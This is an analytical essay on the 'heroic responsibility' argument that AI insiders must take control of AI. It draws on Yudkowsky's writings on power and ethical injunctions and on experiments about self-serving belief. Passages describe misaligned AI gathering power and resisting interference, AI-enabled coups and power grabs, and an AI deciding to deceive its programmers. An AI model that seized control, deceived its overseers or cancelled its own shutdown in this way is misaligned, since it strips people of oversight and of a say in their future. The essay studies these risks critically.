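# Heroic responsibility, savior narratives and self-serving belief among AI insiders

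## What it means to think you must take control of AI

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence believe that it could bring a catastrophe on the whole of humanity, and that they or their company have to be the ones who prevent it. From there a person can reason to a further conclusion: that they ought to take control of the technology, and perhaps of a good deal else. The full argument has five steps:

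1. A catastrophe from AI is likely.
2. Other people will not prevent it.
3. I can prevent it, or my group can.
4. We can do so only if we hold control.
5. Taking control is therefore our duty.

"Control" ranges from building the best systems, and so having a large say in how the whole industry behaves, to a power grab. A power grab means taking control over others without a legitimate process and beyond the reach of ordinary checks such as courts, elections and a free press. The argument for both has the same structure, so someone who has accepted it for the mild kind of control has already done much of the reasoning needed to justify a power grab.

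### The people and the vocabulary

The catastrophe usually starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI slightly differently, as a system that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's leaders were already speaking openly of AGI's arrival.

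Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The standard worry is that a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather power and resources, since these help with almost any goal, and to stop people from interfering. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out this reasoning, then adds that an AGI that does exactly what its controllers want would give them more concentrated power than anyone has ever held, and that plausibly no human being can be trusted with it. Solving the technical problem of alignment therefore makes the question of who is in charge more pressing.

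An AI insider is someone, such as a founder, executive, director or senior researcher, whose position at an AI company gives them access to or authority over its most capable systems. The position matters because companies use their newest systems internally, where the public can't see them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that if AI began to improve AI very quickly inside one company, the company or a small group within it could use the gains for its own benefit without outsiders seeing any warning sign.

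Much of the early thinking about these dangers came from two overlapping movements. The rationalist community formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet forum LessWrong, and focuses on clear reasoning and the risks of AI. Effective altruism tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and has been a major funder of AI safety work. Yudkowsky also popularised the ideal of heroic responsibility, which means taking full responsibility for securing an outcome, whatever one's role and whoever else is in charge. This ideal closely fits the last step of the argument.

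### Forecasts, comparisons and a moral claim

The five steps are not all claims of the same kind, and they don't all go wrong in the same way.

The claim that a catastrophe is likely is a forecast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several estimates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, said 20 percent in 2023. In a survey from the same year, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. None of these figures makes catastrophe more likely than not, but even a one-in-ten chance of losing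 everything could justify drastic measures if the other steps in the argument held. The forecast is also disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats the expectation that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI as one of three rival doctrines. Still, people who don't run AI companies share this forecast, which counts against the idea that insiders made it up to suit themselves.

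To claim that only control will work is also to forecast that laws, treaties, public warnings and published safety research would all fall short. Someone can accept all the earlier claims and still reject this one. Amodei does something close to this in his own writing, as we'll see.

The last step is moral. Even if seizing control would prevent a catastrophe, it would take away other people's say over their future without asking them, and a person needs some further principle to get from "this would work" to "I must do it". The point in *Misalignment or misuse?* about trust also applies here, because a seizure could itself be a catastrophe.

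The remaining two claims, that other people will fail and that one's own group can succeed, both compare oneself with others. Anthropic combines them in explaining its own founding. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls the decision to build a dangerous technology a "calculated bet", on the grounds that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even without him. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a forum post critical of the companies, lists among the reasons they might give that a less careful laboratory, or China, would otherwise build it first.

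*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the newest version of the argument. Amodei writes that AI brings serious risks, that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be without the company. It would do this through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices because recruits and customers reward them. He concedes that this works better for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. But he stops well short of the argument's conclusion. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, proposes legislation that would limit the speed of development, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

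### Where self-interest gets in

The two comparisons are the weak points of the argument for taking control. The argument works only if taking control lowers the chance of catastrophe, compared with leaving matters to others, by enough to outweigh the harm that taking control does in itself. The chance of catastrophe if the believer takes control must include both the failure of their own AI and their own misuse of it.

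Exaggerating the general danger of AI raises both *q* and *r*, because the believer's own system is dangerous too, so on its own it gives them no reason to prefer themselves. But a low opinion of others raises only *q*, and a high opinion of oneself lowers only *r*. These errors can matter even if they are small and unintentional. Suppose that both probabilities are really 20 percent, and that the believer misjudges each by five points in their own favour. They will see 25 percent against 15 and conclude that taking control would remove two-fifths of the danger, when it would remove none. The effect does not depend on these particular numbers.

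One practical reason to expect such errors is that believing others will build the technology anyway makes it much easier to take part. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger. In this case, if the researcher stays away, OpenAI probably destroys the world regardless, and if OpenAI closed, Google would do it. Joining brings a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps some power and fame, so every personal incentive favours it. The same page cautions that this sort of explanation is somewhat overdone, which seems right even from a cynical point of view, since a belief can benefit the person who holds it and still be true.

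Some evidence supports the claim that others will fail. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, describes how President Trump refused and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. But by November Amodei could point to a White House accord that favoured outside evaluators and a hotline with China for reporting incidents. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) rejects the claim outright, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. The claim can also be self-fulfilling, since each company that joins the race because it expects the others to continue gives them another reason to do so.

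A high opinion of one's own group is even harder to check. If three laboratories enter the race because each believes it is more careful than the other two, at least two of them are wrong, though all three may feel equally sure. Holding a powerful position is also weak evidence of being fit for it. Amodei said in a podcast interview that pure chance played a part in which companies gained so much power (Fortune, 2026).

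This good opinion also benefits the company. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent 2026) describes "existential risk" as Anthropic's marketing department. If that is right, the company also has a self-interested reason to forecast catastrophe. But a frightening forecast helps sell a company's products only if buyers and regulators also believe that the company is more careful than its rivals.

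### Sincere and right, sincere and wrong, or a pretext

A company leader who makes the argument in public may be sincere and right that the danger is real, that others would fail, and that the leader's control would avert it. The leader may also be sincere but wrong about at least one of those things. Or the leader may not much believe the argument and use it as a pretext for gaining power or money they want anyway. "Right" here means only that the first four steps of the argument are true. Whether a duty follows from them is a separate moral question.

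All three leaders would say much the same things. For a long time they would also act alike, raising money, hiring the best researchers, building the strongest system they can and warning about their rivals. The response to Amodei's September essay proposing the slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), shows how hard it is to judge a leader by words alone. Amodei argued that leaving AI unbuilt would deprive humanity of its benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of bending regulation to its advantage. Alberto found interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale to a proposal that did not go nearly far enough. Karpf, who has spent years dissecting technology executives' manifestos, thinks nobody can read the essay neutrally, and that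 readers see responsible leadership or a huckster depending on whether they already trust Amodei.

Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but complains that good intentions warp in predictable ways. He observes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring every company to do the testing that Anthropic already does. This pattern fits a pretext, but it also fits a sincere leader who thinks his company's practices are right and wants them to become law. Karpf's remark that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the share sale carries more weight, because it concerns what Amodei is willing to give up. Amodei replies, in effect, that Anthropic has at many points sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the company gave up, what it expected in return and what it considered and turned down, and most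 of this information is held inside the company.

Anthropic has committed to hosting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company with employee-like access. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent without government backing, because they would either earn as much as Anthropic's staff, paid by funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic, or earn a fraction of that and eventually apply for jobs there.

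Knowing all of a leader's motives would still not show whether the leader was right. Amodei's central claim compares the present world with one in which Anthropic never existed, and nobody can observe the second. If no catastrophe happens, Anthropic may have prevented one, or the danger may have been smaller than the company's founders thought.

The believer's only advantage over an outsider is knowing whether they are consciously lying. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered, usually without noticing, by what one wants to be true. It can produce a self-serving belief, a sincere belief held partly because it benefits the believer. To the believer, it feels like any other conclusion. Rechecking the argument may not help, because the same preferences can bias the second check too. *Claude's Constitution* warns Anthropic's models about a version of this problem, in which a series of plausible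 steps convinces them that an unusual and harmful act is justified, and says that this sometimes happens to humans too. Believers who want to know whether their belief is self-serving therefore need outside evidence, but the people they can most easily ask are often colleagues with the same salary, shares and reasons for having joined.

### Why it matters more at an AI company

At most firms, an executive with an inflated sense of duty can do only limited damage, because seizing power has always required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary workers, who can refuse. Anthropic describes this need for cooperation as a natural check that advanced AI could remove by doing those people's work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines this danger at length. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay covered in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei counts AI companies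 themselves among the actors to worry about. Anthropic's constitution ranks an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of humans using AI, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the most catastrophic outcomes.

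## The first AI safety thinkers warn against their own motives (2000–2008)

People worried about the motives of AI builders before any of today's leading AI companies existed. In the years after 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky was planning to save the world with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In those same years, he worked out why people, himself included, should distrust their own conviction that they ought to be in charge.

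### A movement to help save the world

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks the Singularity, the creation of intelligence greater than human, is desirable and works to bring it about. Merely expecting it isn't enough. The text, which Yudkowsky revised in April 2001, gives rough ratings for commitment of 25 percent for helping when an opportunity turns up, 50 percent for looking for opportunities and 80 percent for planning and creating them. In *The Plan to Singularity*, also from 2000, he said he intended to spend his life bringing the Singularity about.

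Yudkowsky's reward for this work was a clear conscience. He wrote that 150,000 people died every day, and that he could look any abused child or starving beggar in the eye because he was working to end all such suffering for good. "All you have to do," he wrote, "is try to help save the world." He also thought the work was urgent because sooner or later somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and humanity's best chance was to get the superintelligence first.

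A Singularitarian needs nobody's permission for any of this. If all the others died, the last one would carry on alone. This is close to the later ideal of heroic responsibility.

Yet the Principles give the believer no special standing. Yudkowsky disclaims any authority over other Singularitarians, and he doesn't count someone as a Singularitarian if they would see a Singularity brought about by somebody else as a failure. Even a person who thinks that the first group to build AI will control the universe has to be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian build it. This is a useful test of motive, since someone who only wants to avert the catastrophe should be content for an equally careful rival to do it. But it's easy to pass dishonestly by deciding that no rival is careful enough.

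The warning about human motives appears in a passage on banning technology. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, or molecular-scale engineering, to lead to a short global war, but he opposed regulating it. One reason he gave was that beings with our evolved emotions should not trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards, so he could not presume to know better than the people developing it. This position was convenient for him, because he also feared that regulating nanotechnology would lead to regulating AI. As an exception, he considered any project that deliberately moved against one's own a legitimate target.

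### Keeping the programmers from ruling

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a superintelligence should be built to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and to act where those wishes agree. One of his stated aims was to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind". He wrote that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

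Yudkowsky used two thought experiments to keep his own preferences out of the design. In one, a man called Dennis thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky offers to take anyone's advice about what the AI should do, but will first delete the adviser's name from it, so that nobody can recommend themselves. In the other, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled and cautious enough to build a superintelligence and who honestly fear getting it wrong. He asks what advice he would want them to follow, and follows it himself. This rules out "implement your own values", because he would hate to see them do that.

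These devices limit the AI's goals but not who gets to launch it. The programmers still choose how to work out humanity's wishes and when to switch the system on, and Yudkowsky conceded that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He was unsure whether anyone should preview the result, since a good future might horrify people today much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

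Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following a man's deeper wishes while the man protests, because people are too prone to meddle in other people's lives for those people's own good. A programmer who launched a superintelligence on behalf of humanity's extrapolated wishes would look rather like that politician. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could extrapolate wishes far more reliably than a human, so different precautions apply. But somebody has to judge that the AI is reliable. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the plan only to those who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to a complicated goal, and the builders would presumably make that judgement.

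In the essay, Yudkowsky also takes a low view of other AI projects. He writes that only the Singularity Institute, which published the essay, had even tried to plan for the programmers being wrong about morality, and that he knew of at most one project with enough moral caution. This may well have been true in 2004, when hardly anyone worked on the problem, but in his next writings on the subject he teaches readers to suspect this kind of belief.

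### The sincere revolutionary

In October 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. *Why Does Power Corrupt* argues that a man who gains power over a tribe, takes several wives and gives his own children more of the meat will leave more descendants. But he won't win followers by announcing this plan, and people aren't good enough liars to hide it reliably. So evolution could favour people who sincerely believe that the present rulers are corrupt and that the good of the tribe requires their overthrow.

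Once a young revolutionary wins, other inherited drives take over. Power turns out to feel good, keeping it seems best for everybody, and a few privileges seem a fair reward for his work. He never planned this, even unconsciously, and he sees the old rulers as a worse kind of person than himself. Yudkowsky thought he had noticed the same drive in himself. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he began drafting a story in reply and realised that he could tell only his own side and get away with it. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took several minutes to fade.

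If people feel sure that they would rule well whether or not they would, the feeling is weak evidence. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware" and stresses that the distortion looks from the inside like a plain fact about the world. His remedy is a rule that nobody should cheat their way into power, even when the tribe would gain from it, because the tribe does better if everyone keeps to the rule. He worries about the wording, because people told not to seize power when it merely *seems* beneficial will answer that in their case it really is.

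*Ethical Injunctions* calls this kind of rule an ethical injunction, meaning one that a person keeps even when they conclude that breaking it would do good, because they don't trust their own reasoning. The post also gives another reason for such rules. Some acts occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered, so any calculation that omits those reasons makes the acts look better than they are.

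Yudkowsky remains a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. He recommends the rule because humans who follow it get better results, not because he considers it a basic moral truth. Creatures that exaggerated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. How strict the rule should be therefore depends on how badly human judgement errs, and in which direction. Several readers noticed that this resembles the view of the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that an ideal reasoner could calculate each case while ordinary people should mostly follow rules.

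### How much the belief is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that seizing control is necessary in 1 case in 100. An AI insider believes it is necessary in 90 percent of those cases, but also in 10 percent of the cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 cases, the insider would correctly see a need for control in 9 of the 10 where it exists, and wrongly see one in 99 of the other 990. The belief would therefore be right in 9 cases out of 108, or about 8 percent of the time.

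So the belief does carry some information, since it raises the probability from 1 percent to 8. How much it carries depends mainly on the rate of false alarms:

| How often the insider sees a need that isn't there | How often the belief is right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 1% |

The insider would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.9 percent to be right more often than wrong. Getting better at spotting real emergencies barely helps, because an insider who never missed one would still be right only 9 percent of the time. Yudkowsky is in effect arguing that the false-alarm rate is high and that the insider can't feel it. The result also depends on the starting figure: if control were necessary in 10 cases in 100, the same insider would be right half the time. Someone with a low opinion of every rival will naturally start from a high figure.

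Even an 8 percent chance that a seizure is necessary does not settle whether to attempt it. With the original numbers, acting on the belief every time does more good than harm only if a necessary seizure does more than 11 times as much good as a needless one does harm. Someone who thinks that human extinction is at stake may say that it easily does. A reader of *Ends Don't Justify Means* asked about a similar case, with an astronomically large number of lives at stake, and was told that higher stakes make it more important not to rely on possibly corrupted judgement. The reasoning is that a mistake does more harm when the stakes are higher. This seems incomplete, because wrongly holding back does more harm then too. The reply is stronger where a needless seizure would itself be permanent, as one backed by a superintelligence might be.

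### Conjecture about evolution

The evolutionary story is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky offered no data for it. He told readers they could call it a just-so story if they must, and admitted that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one man from getting far above the rest. Commenters on *Why Does Power Corrupt* proposed other explanations. Ruthless people may be better at getting to the top, as Stalin was. Powerful people may also keep the flaws they always had, but face larger temptations and have nobody left to contradict them. One commenter argued that the evolutionary story fits Hitler and Stalin badly, since neither used much of his power for personal indulgence. A later discussion, *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt*, adds that yes-men can persuade a ruler that random ideas are doing good.

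Most of these rival explanations do not weaken the case for the rule, because the arithmetic holds whatever makes false alarms common. Laboratory evidence on self-serving belief, the subject of the next section, therefore matters more than the prehistory. But the mechanism does affect who should worry. Carl Shulman objected that people differ, and that Silicon Valley gives power to a different sort of person than elections or Chinese party politics do. Yudkowsky replied that he had not heard that all Silicon Valley chief executives were wise and benevolent.

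Yudkowsky's argument makes one large exception, for machines. He thought a well-designed AI would not be corrupted by power, because that tendency is a specific human adaptation. He could therefore warn humans against seizing power while planning to build an AI that could hold it safely. Commenters pointed out that flawed humans would be writing the code, and that competition between AIs might reward the same behaviour even without human ancestry.

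### Reform, and reasoning one's way out

Every reformer thinks the people in charge are doing badly and someone else would do better. Giving that belief little weight might seem to favour whoever already holds power. Hanson raised a related problem about *Ethical Injunctions*, that a society choosing which rules to put beyond question may well include "Never question our noble leader".

Yudkowsky's rule forbids only *cheating* to seize power. A reformer can still campaign, persuade and stand for election, all of which subject the reformer's judgement to other people's. The argument also counts against incumbents, who feel just as sincerely that everyone needs them to stay. The hard case is a tyranny that cannot be removed lawfully. George Washington, whom Yudkowsky admires for refusing a crown, had first led an armed rebellion. Yudkowsky accepts that someone could in theory have no ethical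 choice except to take the crown, but says they would have to overcome a great deal of scepticism.

One commenter asked why an altruist should not take power anyway, since somebody will and a person who knows about corruption is probably a little safer than average. Others replied that if the altruist refuses, it may be that nobody takes power, and that a corrupted altruist loses everything, including their original goals. The first reply fails if someone is bound to take power regardless. AI companies now tend to make a similar claim about AGI, that someone will build it whether or not they do.

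Allowing exceptions creates a deeper problem, because a clever person can accept everything Yudkowsky says about bias, redo the calculation with an allowance for it, and still conclude that breaking the rule is worthwhile. He replies that the second calculation runs on the same hardware as the first. By the same reasoning, an AI that decides to deceive its programmers should shut down automatically, without a chance to reconsider, because the fault that led to the deception would probably also lead it to cancel the shutdown. He adds that people should ask whether they have outgrown their ethics before they are tempted. He had also noticed that people who revise their ethics always seem to make them more lenient, which is good evidence of motivated reasoning, since honest corrections should sometimes make them stricter. One commenter argued that everyone who has carried out an evil plan for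 the greater good did the calculation and found in favour of the plan.

The wiki page *Ethical Injunction* gives a reason that doesn't depend on bias. A murderer confesses to a priest only because priests don't testify. If priests made exceptions for murder, they would hear no such confessions and have nothing to report. An AI insider is in a similar position to the priest if colleagues and the public allow access to a powerful system only because they expect the insider not to use it to take over.

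People still can't install an automatic shutdown in their own heads, and Yudkowsky doubted that he could endorse rules that hold in every possible situation. A habit of self-examination isn't strong evidence of safety either. Hanson remarked that people who know about a temptation like to collect stories of the times they resisted it, and that the new tribal chief may have resisted dozens of times before becoming like the old one. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He would praise each refusal, but he would not trust the person with unchecked power without a systematic record that neutral third parties vouched for.

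## What experiments show about self-serving belief

Psychologists and economists have tested parts of Yudkowsky's claim that people who get a chance at power sincerely come to believe they should have it. People tend to judge fairness in their own favour, avoid awkward facts and overrate their own morality. The evidence is much weaker that they also convince themselves that others can't be trusted, which is the belief an AI insider would need to justify taking control.

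### How people reason towards a conclusion they want

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept it only if they can find enough support. But the wish affects where they look for that support. Someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may remember more of their past successes than failures, and work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life. They don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, or that with a different wish they might have argued the opposite.

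Strong evidence can therefore still force people to accept conclusions they dislike. But the case for taking control rests on hard-to-check comparisons with rivals, and an intelligent person can find respectable arguments on either side. If Kunda is right, wishes influence beliefs most on questions like these.

Kunda also discusses an objection from critics in the 1970s that people might reach flattering conclusions without wanting them to be true. A founder may rate their own team as the most careful simply because they know more about its precautions than about anyone else's. To show that wanting a conclusion affects belief, an experimenter has to give similar people the same information but different interests.

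Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Philip Tetlock found that this happened only if people knew they would have to justify themselves before they saw the evidence. Telling them afterwards, but before they gave their judgement, made no difference. Time pressure made the same kinds of bias worse. If these results carry over to AI companies, outside scrutiny will do more good when it starts before the leaders have made up their minds, and the time pressure of a race will make decisions about who should be in charge more biased.

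Kunda points out that trying to be accurate helps people only if they have a better way of reasoning and recognise it as better. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions thought harder but made worse predictions, because they gave more weight to irrelevant information.

### Two sides of one lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer addressed the 1970s objection by assigning interests at random. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), pairs of participants read the same file about a collision between a motorcycle and a car, then bargained over a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Before bargaining, each guessed what a judge would award and said what they thought was fair. Plaintiffs gave higher figures than defendants, even though both could earn a bonus for guessing the judge's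 award accurately.

The experimenters also varied when people learned which side they were on. Of the pairs who knew from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who found out only after reading the file. The bias seems to have formed mostly while people were reading, which fits Kunda's account and Tetlock's finding about timing. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) likewise conclude from their experiments that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. They also found that correcting the bargainers' bias reduced failed negotiations.

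AI insiders are usually in the same position as the people who knew their side from the start. Someone who joins a company early in their career will learn much of what they know about its rivals as an employee with a financial stake in its success.

Babcock and Loewenstein found the same pattern outside the laboratory, among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. In pay negotiations, each side chose "comparable" school districts that favoured its own case, and this bias was correlated with strikes. These were experienced negotiators dealing with real money, so they resemble company executives more than students do. But they may have chosen their comparisons as a tactic, without believing in them, and they weren't randomly assigned to sides. By contrast, when Dahl and Ransom surveyed Mormons in 1999 about tithing, or giving a tenth of one's income to the church, they found little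 sign that people defined "income" to suit themselves.

### Choosing not to know

Another way to protect a comfortable belief is to avoid finding out whether it is true. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) studied this with a version of the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, decides how much money each of two people gets. In the plain version, the dictator could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About 74 percent chose the even split.

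In the other version, the dictator still got $6 from the first option and $5 from the second, but did not know what the stranger would get. A coin toss had decided whether the $6 option would leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and the dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. About half didn't click. When the $6 option left the stranger with $1, only 37 percent of dictators chose fairly, including 75 percent of those who had looked and none of those who hadn't. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to others or to themselves.

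Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, so laziness might explain some of this. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders that took equal effort to open, one revealing the stranger's payment and the other keeping it hidden. They also made the choices anonymous even to the experimenters. Fair choices fell from 78 percent to 22 percent. But only 54 students took part, half of them as recipients, and the percentages imply about nine dictators in each group compared.

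The effect is smaller in larger bodies of evidence. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions, found that 40 percent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. It also found that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the fall in the original experiment. The effect also depends a good deal on the experiment's set-up. In one close variant, 78 percent of dictators chose to look, and selfish choices were not significantly more common than when everyone could see the payments.

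It is also unclear how much of this ignorance is self-serving. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran four studies with a total of 4,626 people. Each replicated the original result and added a condition in which the chooser divided money between two strangers and got none of it. These choosers had no selfish choice to excuse, yet many still didn't look. Comparing the two conditions, Exley and Kessler estimated that at most 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance came from a wish to protect one's image. Possible explanations for the rest include inattention, confusion and laziness.

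At AI companies, then, failing to ask an awkward question is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. An executive who never finds out whether a rival's safety work is good may be protecting the belief that only their own company can be trusted, or may just be busy. Either way, they will make decisions without information that could have changed their mind.

### Distrusting the person you could take from

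*Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) is the closest of the well-known studies to the question of whether other people can be trusted, which neither of these experiments addresses. In the design described in an early draft (Di Tella and Perez-Truglia, 2011), two players each earned ten tokens by doing small tasks. One player, the dictator, could take some of the tokens of the other, the recipient. At the same time, the recipient chose whether to sell all the tokens to the experimenter for $2 each, or for $1 each plus a private side payment of $10. Taking the side payment was a kind of corruption, because it enriched the recipient and halved the value of both players' tokens.

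The dictator had to decide without knowing what the recipient had done. How greedy the decision looked depended on what the dictator believed, as the payments show:

| Tokens taken | If the recipient is honest (dictator / recipient) | If the recipient takes the side payment (dictator / recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 / $20 | $10 / $20 |
| 2 | $24 / $16 | $12 / $18 |
| 8 | $36 / $4 | $18 / $12 |

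Taking eight tokens leaves an honest recipient with almost nothing, but looks more like righting a wrong if the recipient is corrupt. The experimenters let some dictators take up to eight tokens and others only two, without telling either group about the other. Those who could take more took more, and were also more likely to believe that the recipient had taken the side payment, even though they could win a prize for accurately guessing how many recipients had done so.

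This is close to the belief that others cannot be trusted, so I must have control. The two groups of dictators faced the same kind of recipients and had the same information about them. They differed only in how much they could take, and that changed their opinion of the recipient. An AI insider whose company pulls ahead is in a similar position, because the lead increases the control the company could take but doesn't make its rivals any less trustworthy.

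Still, the dictators weren't protecting themselves or anyone else. Roberto Weber, who had worked on the ignorance experiment, later helped design a game that is closer to the case for seizing control. In *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2019), Ann and Bob start with 10 units each. Ann moves first and may take any even number of units from Bob. Bob can then take units from Ann, but he must spend half a unit for each one he takes. If Ann takes 6, Bob can spend his remaining 4 to take 8 back, leaving both with 8. If she takes all 10, Bob can't take any back. Ann can therefore justify taking Bob's units as self-defence if she believes he was going to take hers.

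The experimenters asked people in Ann's position how much they thought Bob would take, and asked the same question of neutral observers who had nothing to gain from thinking badly of him. The two groups gave virtually identical answers, so having a motive to distrust Bob made no measurable difference, and both groups came close to what people in Bob's position actually took.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues then went back to the 2015 data and found that the dictators who could take the most had been about right about the recipients, while those who could take only a little had been too generous. If, hypothetically, 60 percent of recipients were corrupt, and the first group guessed 60 percent and the second 50, the first group would be more cynical but correct. The researchers repeated the 2015 experiment in Switzerland with a larger sample and again found a difference between the groups, but no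 excessive cynicism compared with neutral observers or the truth. They suggest that people like to think well of others, and that having something to gain from distrust corrects this overly generous view without making them too cynical.

These results challenge the idea that insiders exaggerate how bad their rivals are, because a person who gains the chance to take control may just become more realistic. But the participants were guessing about people much like themselves, with a clear range of possible actions, and they had a reason to be accurate. Nobody pays an AI executive for an accurate forecast of how a rival would behave with AGI, and there are no past cases to check the forecast against. Payment for accuracy does sometimes matter. In an experiment on charity, people who gave nothing underestimated how much others gave. A simple reward for accuracy didn't correct this, though a more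 elaborate one seemed to.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues also mention a study by Bartling and Özdemir of the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will", which is common among people who build AI. Participants did not use the excuse where there was a strong social norm against the act. A norm against building AI is presumably weak inside an AI company, where building it is everyone's job.

Being right to distrust others doesn't justify taking control. If a large share of people in Bob's position would use their power to take from Ann, then a large share of people in Ann's position would probably do the same to Bob. The figures support her taking control only if she thinks they don't apply to her.

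### Believing in one's own goodness

Most people think they are more moral than average. This could be partly reasonable, since we know more about our own conduct than about a stranger's. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay tried to separate the reasonable part from the rest. They asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on traits to do with morality, sociability and competence. They found that nearly everyone inflated their own moral qualities beyond what was reasonable, and by more than they inflated their sociability or competence.

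Some of those 270 people must really have been more moral than average, though the study can't show which ones. It still supports Yudkowsky's point that feeling fit for power is weak evidence of being fit for it, since nearly everyone overrates their own morals.

It is less clear that people believe this because it benefits them. The inflation had no relationship with self-esteem, which counts against the theory that people flatter themselves to feel good. Tappin and McKay left its purpose open. It may help people convince others. Ging-Jehli and colleagues cite experimental evidence from Schwardmann and van der Weele for the theory that people deceive themselves about their own abilities in order to deceive others more effectively. This is close to Yudkowsky's story about the sincere revolutionary, although it concerns ability rather than virtue. Company founders constantly have to persuade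 investors and recruits.

Some people go much further than thinking themselves a little better than average. In *Communal Narcissism* (2012), Jochen Gebauer and colleagues asked participants to write down their grandest thoughts about themselves. Some gave the typical narcissist's answer, that they were the most intelligent person, while others wrote that they were the most helpful. The researchers used answers of the second kind to build the Communal Narcissism Inventory, a questionnaire that includes a statement about bringing peace and justice to the world. People who score highly on it want what ordinary narcissists want, including power and a sense of entitlement, but satisfy those wants by seeing themselves as exceptionally caring. Their scores were largely independent of those on the usual test for narcissism, so somebody could seem modest about their intelligence and still think of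 themselves as a saviour.

The questionnaire would work badly on the leaders of AI companies. Expecting to transform the world's welfare is a sign of grandiosity in most people, but someone who runs a leading AI company could expect it from a fairly sober view of the job. A high score wouldn't show whether a leader has an inflated self-image or an accurate view of an unusual position.

### What power adds

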